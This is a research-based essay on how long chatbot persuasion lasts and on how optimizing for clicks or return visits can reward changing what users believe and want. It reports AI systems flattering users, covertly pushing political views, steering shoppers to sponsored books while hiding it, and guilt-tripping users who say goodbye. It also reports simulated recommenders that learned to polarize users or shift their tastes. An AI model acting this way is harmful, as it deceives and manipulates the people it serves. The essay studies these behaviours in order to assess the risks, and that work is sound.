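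A viewer who clicks on a misleading thumbnail discovers within seconds that the video has no knockout in it. A person who follows a chatbot's flattering advice may lose a friend over the following months and blame the friend. Participants gave the harmful version higher immediate ratings and were more inclined to return to it, so users may never turn away from flattering chatbots as viewers eventually do from misleading thumbnails. But intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, and the participants had only one conversation. Some people might tire of constant agreement after a hundred conversations, or notice that the advice keeps turning out badly.

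The Claude data offer some evidence on this last possibility. People gave positive ratings less often than usual when their conversations contained signs that they had already acted on the chatbot's judgments or sent messages it had written, sometimes with expressions of regret. People who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, however, still rated their conversations favorably. These comparisons are between different people, only some of whom gave ratings, so they can't establish what caused the difference. But they fit the idea that people withdraw their approval when they see that the advice harmed them, and that a false belief can keep them from seeing it.

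## How long the effects of AI persuasion last, 2024 to 2026

In the experiments on flattering chatbots, researchers questioned people soon after a conversation, too early to learn whether they kept their new opinions. Since 2024, several research groups have instructed chatbots to change people's minds about politics, morality or conspiracy theories, then questioned the same people again weeks or months later. Nearly all of these chatbots were only instructed to persuade, whereas Meta and Baidu trained their ad-writing models on clicks and conversions. The follow-ups are therefore evidence of how long AI persuasion can last, but not of how training on people's real responses would change that.

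### Calculating what is left

Researchers often report persistence as a share of the original effect:

share retained = (later difference from the control group) ÷ (difference right after the conversation).

A control is necessary because opinions also drift on their own. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued for a more lenient or a stricter view, and four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

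When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating of the acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral conversations also fell, by 0.03 points at first and by 0.20 points after two weeks. The drop was therefore 0.47 points larger in the leniency conversations both times, which means that 100 percent of the effect remained after two weeks. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect may even have grown, but it did not grow relative to the neutral conversations.

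That figure may still overstate the chatbot's effect. The chatbot argued for leniency only about acts that a participant had rated above the midpoint, and extreme answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that this doesn't explain their results, but the acts in the neutral conversations started near the middle, so they are a poor test of whether it does.

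*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger sample of 400 people. Talking with an AI increased their intellectual humility, roughly their willingness to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was practically the same after 14 days.

### From one month to ten

Effects on political opinions have faded faster. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for positions on British political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. A month later, they recontacted people who had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36 percent of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 percent in another.

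The longest follow-up so far is in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The study compared how well several leading models and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, changed people's views on ten policies. In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again, and 2,782 of them, about two-thirds, gave their views. The median delay was ten months.

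Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers report that 14 percent of the AI's effect and 5 percent of the humans' effect remained. The figures above give about 15 percent for the AI, presumably because they are rounded.

These shares are very uncertain. The AI's later effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3 to 26 percent of the original effect. For the humans, the range is from slightly below zero to 26 percent. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points after ten months, but the study can't establish that its effects fade more slowly than the humans' do. The researchers also hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, although they had for the experiments.

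Most of the persuasive effect seems to fade early, while a small remainder lasts much longer. After ten months, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained. If the effect had faded at a constant rate, a 60 percent loss in the first month would have left only about a thousandth of a point by then. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

### Conspiracy theories and other factual beliefs

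Conversations with AI have changed belief in conspiracy theories more durably than political opinions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes, while a control group talked to the model about something else. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent, and the researchers detected no fading after ten days or two months. In their original analysis, belief changed by 0.03 points on a 100-point scale between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up.

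The researchers later had to correct the study. According to Meagan Phelan, writing for Science's publisher, they had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern, while the researchers said a reanalysis upheld their findings. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The accompanying summary still gives a reduction of about 20 percent that lasted two months.

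Perhaps the effect lasted because the chatbot gave people specific facts that undermined their reasons for the belief. It is hard to return to a belief after learning why a photograph doesn't prove what you thought it did, whereas people who have come to favor a policy will soon hear the case against it again. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, cite later work in which the effect on conspiracy beliefs disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence.

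In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid participants to discuss social media. For about a week, one group's chatbot argued that social media benefits mental health whenever the subject came up, while another group's chatbot gave both sides. The researchers then tracked participants' answers to five questions. Eight weeks later, 35 percent of the overall effect remained. On the factual question of whether scientists agree that social media is harmful, 56 percent remained. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, and both had fallen again a week later.

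| What the conversation changed | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments, toward leniency | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Views on social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Views on social media | 9 weeks | 16% |
| Political opinions, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Political opinions, several AI models | 10 months (median) | 14% |
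| Political opinions, human persuaders | 10 months (median) | 5% |

People can keep a corrected belief without getting better at judging new claims. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month, sometimes with help from a chatbot. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 percent while they were using it. By week 4, however, their unaided accuracy on new items right after a session was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. Their unaided accuracy before each session did not change significantly, so they may have briefly stopped thinking for themselves rather than lost a skill.

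### Donations that did not repeat

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could raise real money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and had them talk to either the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could then donate any part of the £1 to that charity.

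People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 and asked again, without any persuasion. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, which was within the margin of error. At most, about a third of the original lead could plausibly have remained.

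The AI therefore raised more in the first donation, but the extra giving apparently did not continue without another appeal. A fundraiser who measured only the first donation could have expected too much from later ones. The follow-up also showed no sign that people felt pressured and gave less the next time, as shoppers might after a misleading sale. But it tested one small donation after one conversation, and people who receive such appeals every week could react differently.

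### Does less thought mean faster fading?

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, a new opinion lasts longer when people think carefully about the argument for it, because they connect the argument to other things they know. Under this model, people who are persuaded by a shortcut, such as the sheer number of arguments, make fewer of these connections, so their new opinions tend to fade faster.

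This model seems to predict that the AI's effects would fade faster than the human persuaders' effects, yet after ten months 14 percent of the AI's effect was left and only 5 percent of theirs. In the debates on policy, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to examine its claims and think of objections.

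The result counts only weakly against the model, because the researchers did not measure how much people thought. People felt they learned more from the AI when it could write at full length and speed than when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Perhaps they read its messages carefully and thought more. The margins of error are also wide enough that the human persuaders' effects could have faded more slowly than the AI's. A better test would compare the full-speed and limited versions of the AI after ten months, since the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions and instructed both to persuade by providing information.

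Even if the model is right, optimizing for an immediate response could sometimes produce lasting effects. An optimizer would favor shortcuts only if they worked better at first, and in these debates the persuaders who made the most factual claims had the largest immediate effects. But inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

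In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to push a political view during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they assigned 3,160 of them at random to one of three groups:

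- **Covert persuasion.** For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the person's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This policy would give everyone regular cash payments.
- **Overt persuasion.** People used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.
- **No persuasion.** People used the ordinary chatbot throughout.

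Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Fading explains only part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of conversations in the covert group, and four in ten people never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page to give the chatbot more chances to bring it up. They had chosen basic income partly because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. Chances to bring up abortion would have been far rarer, since it came up in 0.04 percent of conversations.

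Exposure alone doesn't explain the gap either. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the approximate effect on those who received an argument because of the instruction:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is about a fifth of the overt effect. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, and a passing remark is probably much less convincing than a sustained argument. People whose earlier conversations had more openings received over twice as many arguments as people whose conversations had the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

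There is also some evidence that the covert effect fades. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. People with a recent opening may differ from others in ways that make them easier to persuade, so the decline can't be attributed to time alone.

Timing also favored the overt conversation, because people rated their views immediately after it. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect had faded as GPT-4o's effect did in 2025, it would have been about 0.14 after a month. At the ten-month rate it would have been about 0.05, not much more than the covert effect at the end of eight weeks. These are guesses based on other experiments, but they suggest the tenfold difference would not have lasted.

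People exposed to covert persuasion were more likely than the group without persuasion to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Each difference was only about 0.12 standard deviations. Their trust in the service and the number of messages they sent did not fall detectably, perhaps because they were paid to use it every week. A company that used covert persuasion could lose users later, but the experiment ended too early to test this.

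### Sponsored books

A chatbot that recommends products has plenty of opportunities to persuade, since customers come to it for recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways.

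| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an accuracy score. It averages the share of each person's guesses that were correct and counts people who noticed no bias as zero.

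To test whether people really wanted the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 to give up their book. About 35 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored, and let everyone decide again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most therefore stood by their choice even after learning about the steering. In the search group, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which could have been chance.

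All of this happened in one session of about 11 minutes, so it shows how people react immediately after discovering manipulation, not whether the effects last for weeks. Nobody had read the book yet or had to decide whether to trust the same chatbot again. In ordinary shopping, most customers would also never be told about the manipulation. The chatbots worked partly by describing the other books flatly or raising doubts about them, and someone who enjoys the sponsored book has little reason to wonder about the others.

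### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Follow-up measures of people's opinions are a poor guide to how they will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to open another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

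The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero, but with so few points a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. With 15 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

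Comparing the strategies provides stronger evidence. Versions of the chatbot that people felt they had learned more from tended to change their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between perceived learning and signatures were slightly negative and not significant. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the chatbot combine all the strategies.

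Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. It is therefore risky to infer lasting action from lasting opinions. Someone who is still slightly more favorable to a policy after ten months may still not sign a petition for it, and a supporter who signed after a conversation may have no new belief that could persist.

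The response a developer optimizes for also matters. A chatbot trained to get signatures would probably focus on getting supporters to act, while one trained to shift opinions in surveys would probably give opponents more facts. If factual beliefs last longer, as the conspiracy study suggests, the second chatbot might have a more lasting influence even if it got fewer signatures. No experiment has compared the two over months.

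### What training might change

The chatbots in the ten-month follow-up, the donation study, the covert experiment and the bookshop all followed written instructions. Their developers had trained them to be generally useful, and nobody had adjusted them based on which conversations led to a donation or a sale. These results are therefore weak evidence of how long the effects would last if a system had learned from millions of such outcomes.

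The closest test is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 percentage points on average, and a small one improved from about 6 points to 9. The chosen replies contained more factual claims, but the share that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points.

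Even this system learned from survey answers given right after a conversation, not from what people did in their own lives. The one-month follow-up covers only the study's first experiment, which ran before the researchers built the reward model. Using that model to choose replies could make the effects last longer, because it favors factual claims, or fade sooner, because people may later discover that some of those claims are false.

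The improved version's effect would have to fade considerably faster than the original's to cancel out the gain. Suppose 40 percent of the small model's original 6-point effect remained after a month, or 2.4 points. The improved version's 9-point effect would fall below that only if less than 27 percent of it lasted. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to the two versions and asking for their opinions again after a month.

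## What the trade-off means for the danger of AI persuasion

A language model that wins Facebook ads 6.7 percent more clicks could be an early sign of machines that can talk people into almost anything. It could also have found little more than the written equivalent of a misleading thumbnail. Someone who leans toward the second view can make a reassuring argument about commercial AI:

1. Companies reward their systems for immediate acts, such as clicks, purchases and thumbs-up ratings.
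2. Training on those rewards favors tricks that work at first and then wear out.
3. A persuader whose tricks have worn out has little lasting power over anyone.
4. Commercial success is therefore weak evidence of dangerous persuasion.

### Tricks that wear out and tricks that don't

The claim that immediate rewards favor tricks that wear out is probably the weakest of the three premises. Early gains on websites rarely turn into later losses, so most of what an optimizer finds seems to keep working. A defender can reply that a better page layout is a poor model for a sales pitch, and that persuasion that uses guilt or fear should wear out faster.

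Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, give this reply some support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye, and collected 1,200 of these farewells from the most popular apps. The chatbots answered 37 percent of them with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they were about to miss something.

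The researchers then tried the same tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity, not enjoyment. In a final experiment, the tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more likely to quit the app and speak badly of it. A company that measured only time spent in the app would have kept using the tactics, even though they might have driven customers away.

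But the experiment measured people's intention to quit, and many people who intend to leave an app never do. The penalty also depended on the wording, and was largest for needy or coercive messages. A company that trained its chatbot to increase time spent and reduce cancellations could therefore end up with one that manipulates people more gently. Flattery may already be an example, since people rate it highly and say they want to use a chatbot that flatters them again.

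### Harms that need only one act

Even a trick that eventually stops working entirely can do serious damage before then. A fraudster needs only one payment, and a hacker needs an employee to disclose only one password.

A vote is also a single act, but a new opinion has to last until election day to affect it. Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments in which AI or human persuaders argued for positions on British policy issues. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 percent supported it right after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Such effects mostly fade within months, but a campaign could hold its conversations in the final week.

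However, a persuasive AI would first have to get people to talk to it. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

An invented example shows when a trick that wears out is still the better choice. Tactic A gets 10 percent of people to act on the first contact, but each contact cuts their later response by a fifth. Tactic B gets a steady 6 percent. If people can act more than once, the total number of acts per 100 people after n contacts is

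A(n) = 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

B(n) = 6n.

| Contacts so far | Acts from the latest contact, A | Total, A | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 24.4 | 18 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 29.5 | 24 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 36.9 | 36 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 39.5 | 42 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 44.6 | 60 |

Tactic A is ahead for the first six contacts, and tactic B is ahead from the seventh on. A fraudster who expects to reach each person once does better with A, while a shop that writes to its customers every week for years does better with B.

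A sender who can switch tactics does even better. Suppose the damage from A also reduces people's response to B. With ten contacts, the best plan is to use B seven times and then A three times, for a total of 66.4 acts instead of 60. A seller who knows when the relationship will end therefore has reason to behave well until shortly before it does. Years of fair treatment would be poor evidence of how a company will act in the month before bankruptcy, or a campaign in the month before an election.

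Tactic A continues to outperform B if the sender can keep reaching new people. Seven hundred messages to the same 100 people produce 39.5 acts with A and 42 with B. If the sender writes once to each of 700 people, A produces 70 acts and B still produces 42. A doesn't lose its effect in this case because nobody sees it twice.

Finding new people usually takes effort, though. If finding a person takes as much effort as sending one message, the best plan with A is to send each person three messages and move on. That brings 6.1 acts per 100 units of effort, barely more than the 6 that B approaches in a long relationship. If finding a person takes as much effort as sending two messages, A's best result falls to 4.9.

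Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could remove a limit on scams and influence campaigns, which have needed human workers. Cheap conversation would let a fraudster approach more people. It would also lower the cost of each message relative to the cost of finding a new victim, which favors patience in the example. Fraudsters with AI may therefore spend more time on each victim, combining B's steady response with A's final grab by chatting pleasantly for weeks before asking for money.

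Success with ads is weak evidence that the same system could empty bank accounts. A click costs nothing, while a bank transfer can cost someone their savings. People guard their passwords more carefully than their attention, and banks block some suspicious payments. This is a fair defense of the reassuring argument, but it now depends on the difference between low-stakes and high-stakes acts rather than on tricks wearing out. AI has already persuaded people to give away small sums and sign real petitions, so the gap between a click and a high-stakes act is narrower than it was.

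### Training on return visits

Companies can also reward their systems for later outcomes. The Chinese video app Kuaishou did this with the time until people came back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe software that ranks videos by combining eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments. Each time the app needs six more videos, the software chooses how much weight to give each prediction. Through reinforcement learning, it tries to minimize

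T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where T₁ is the time between this visit and the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and so on. The discount factor γ was 0.95, so each gap counts 5 percent less than the one before it.

The system optimizes over a shorter period than the endless sum suggests, because later gaps between visits count for less. A gap 14 visits from now counts about half as much as the next one, and someone who opens the app three times a day will reach it in under five days. The company also kept immediate responses, such as watch time and likes, in the reward.

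After 100 days of a live test, people with the new system opened the app 0.45 percent more often than people with the old one, and the number of daily active users was 0.2 percent higher. For someone who opens the app 20 times a week, a 0.45 percent increase is roughly one extra visit every 11 weeks. The old system also learned differently, so the longer horizon may explain only part of the gain. In a simulation that allowed a cleaner comparison, people returned after an average of 2.001 days with a simplified version that counted only the next gap between visits, compared with 1.961 days with one that also counted later gaps.

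Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has trained its ranking on whether people return to what they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent, and the number of active users rose by about 0.1 percent.

A company can optimize for a longer horizon without losing money now. In 2024, Kuaishou tested software that estimates the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that revenue from Kuaishou's live-streaming feed rose by 38.64 percent within a few months. In a separate test on short videos, weekly retention rose by 0.021 percent.

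The premise that companies reward immediate actions is therefore out of date for some of the largest recommender systems. But the gains in return visits have been small so far, so the argument still partly holds. These companies report how often people came back, but not whether the new training changed what those people believed.

### When a longer horizon rewards changing the user

In the two-tactic example, counting more contacts made the gentler tactic the better choice. But a system that counts later outcomes can also gain by changing what people want.

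Suppose a video app shows someone ten videos per visit. They click on six if the videos are about gardening, but on only three if they are about celebrity feuds. Each visit full of feud videos raises the number they click on at the next such visit by one, up to a maximum of nine. After six visits, gardening videos would get 36 clicks and feud videos 33. The totals would be equal after seven visits, and after 20 the feud videos would have 159 clicks to gardening's 120. A system trained to maximize clicks in the current visit would always show gardening, while one trained to maximize clicks over 20 visits would do better by giving the person a taste for feuds.

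*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that software which predicts clicks can become more accurate either by making better predictions or by making people easier to predict. Training on immediate results normally keeps the software from learning to change people, because the benefit arrives too late to affect its score. The paper tests whether software trained this way can still learn to do it.

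In one test, a simple program repeatedly chose between two actions. "Cooperating" lost the program half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next turn. Programs trained only on the current turn almost never learned to cooperate, which was the intended result. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, even though each copy still trained only on the current turn.

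Companies may have outer loops of their own. An engineering team might train a recommender only on today's clicks, but every few months keep whichever version has the best retention. This could favor a version that changes its users, even if nobody asked for one. A short-term training reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole process optimizes only for the short term, though this is an inference from a very simple test.

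Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. With the outer loop, the recommender learned faster, and readers' interests drifted earlier, faster and further from where they started. When recommenders with and without the outer loop were compared at the same accuracy, the loop increased drift only among those that were right more than 60 percent of the time, and reduced it among less accurate ones. Stronger systems may therefore learn to change people's interests in situations where weaker ones would not.

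In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons. Their simulated users began with similar tastes, which changed in response to what the recommender showed them. Users with certain other tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people toward those tastes.

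The researchers scored each recommender by its users' current tastes, which is what engagement measures, then by their original tastes, and finally by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. They also penalized some recommenders during training when users' choices scored badly by either of the last two standards.

| Training | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by random-feed tastes |
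|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but people gained nothing from what it showed them, judged by their original tastes. The short-horizon recommender also changed people, but less. The penalty largely prevented the harm, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would voluntarily accept a 30 percent loss.

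*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a political news recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter finding out which side a person was on, and the second quarter showing them mostly the other side's articles, which they rarely clicked. For the rest, it showed articles from their own side, which they now clicked more often. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users, including some who were not in its training, but not to the centrist, because it didn't work on them. Polarizing people earned the recommender very little extra reward, since a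 simple rule that recommended at random for ten turns and then stuck with the most successful source got about as many clicks.

In all three simulations, the researchers designed the simulated people so that changing them could benefit the software. The results are good evidence that ordinary training methods will find such an opportunity where it exists, but simulations can't show how often it exists among real people.

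At least one company has deliberately rewarded a change in its users' interests. In training, Pinterest gave extra weight to images that a person engaged with but that were unlike anything the person had liked before. According to Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, the company expects people with more interests to keep coming back. The share of weekly users who used Pinterest for two or more purposes rose by 0.18 percent. The effect was tiny, and helping a gardener discover pottery is harmless, but optimizing for return visits gave the company a commercial reason to change what people like.

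### Language models over several days

Some researchers expect the same problem with chatbots. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a model gradually moves people's wishes toward its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes. El and Zou warn that models competing for an audience could come to shape the preferences the audience uses to judge them. They add that real customers, unlike their simulated ones, could check claims elsewhere and punish false ones.

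In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had answers from a survey about the person, and some had neither. Several changes in how people related to the chatbot came mainly from using it repeatedly, not from what it knew about them. If repeated use alone changes people, a chatbot could have lasting effects that nobody trained it to produce.

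The chatbots in that study used information about people but did not learn from whether those people came back. Chai, the app for chatting with fictional characters, came closer to the recommender systems, but its model learned from whether people kept talking, not from what they did months later. These studies don't show whether a language model optimized for what users do over several months would learn to change them, as the simulated recommenders did.

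### Habits left by short-term rewards

A system with a short horizon can still have lasting effects, because people form habits. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use.

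While the payments lasted, the group used these apps for 56 minutes a day less than people without the offer. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. The group no longer had a financial reason to hold back, so the remaining difference suggests that using an app less today makes a person want it less later. The reverse should also be true, in which case getting someone to use an app for an extra half hour today also increases their use next month.

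A second random group could set daily time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to do so, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. This suggests that people were spending more time than they wanted. Using a model fitted to both experiments, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. Without habit formation, a cautious estimate would be only the 22 minutes that the limits removed, so habit more than doubles the effect of giving in to temptation.

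People also did little to protect themselves from the habit. They correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use even after the payments ended. Yet when they learned three weeks ahead that payments were coming, they cut back beforehand by only 12 percent as much as the model predicts for someone who fully accounts for habit.

The habit faded, which partly supports the reassuring argument. The 12-minute difference was about a fifth of the original difference, and at the same pace of decline it would have halved every four and a half weeks. A habit of opening an app is also different from a belief. But the habit gives whoever controls the app more contacts with the same people, and a persuader with many contacts can use the slower tactic.

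In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction* (2026), the same researchers note that they studied adults before short videos spread across social media, so today's apps may be either more or less habit-forming than the ones they studied. Their participants were not typical Americans, though adjusting for this raised the estimated effect of self-control problems. The brief mentions that Meta and Google lost a landmark case in March 2026 over deliberately addictive design.

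The evidence of habit is thinner for chatbots. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) draws on interviews and diaries in which people who used chatbots for emotional support described a growing reliance that began well before any crisis. Some sessions lasted four hours. These methods can't separate a habit the chatbot created from a need people already had.

### Slow feedback and users who can leave

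Training for lasting influence is much harder than training for clicks. Suppose half of a chatbot's users return the next month. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 50.1 percent, a company needs about 3.9 million people in each group, and it must wait a month for the result. Detecting a rise in click-through rate from 5 to 5.5 percent takes about 31,000 people in each group and perhaps a day. A return visit also follows dozens of earlier recommendations or replies, and the company can't easily tell which brought the person back.

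Even Kuaishou, with its enormous audience, had trouble training its software to get people to return. Cai and colleagues report that holidays, news events and existing habits all affect when someone returns. People often take hours or days to come back, and by then the software has changed, which can make training unstable.

Pinterest therefore trains on early signs that a person will return later. To find these signs, its researchers studied people who had barely used the site for two weeks and tried to predict which would become regular users. About 4 percent did. Given one person who did and one who did not, their model picked the right one 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Saving an image predicted that a person would become a regular user, while clicking on one predicted the opposite once the researchers accounted for how many images the person normally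 saw and clicked.

These early signs can also mislead. Pinterest first lowered the ranking of images that people opened and closed within a second. The main feed's overall results improved, but over a longer period, less active users were becoming less likely to return. Wang and colleagues got better results when they cut the limit for these users to half a second. A company that relies on such signs is still optimizing for a fairly short period, so the difficulty of long-term training makes the reassuring argument somewhat stronger again.

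Users who can leave also limit what a company can do. In the experiment on covert persuasion, people whose chatbot secretly argued for a political view became slightly less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also had the chatbot answer 437 of these users' opening messages again, with instructions to persuade openly. A separate model that predicts which replies people prefer scored the openly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. Training on user approval would therefore tend to discourage open political persuasion. It would do less to discourage covert persuasion, although covert persuasion barely changed people's views in this experiment.

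Users leave only over things they notice and dislike, and some can't easily leave. Losing users can even improve a system's score. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, readers who disliked the top story became less likely to return, and after a few hundred rounds usually only one type of reader was left. The recommender's accuracy had risen partly because the readers who were hardest to predict had left.
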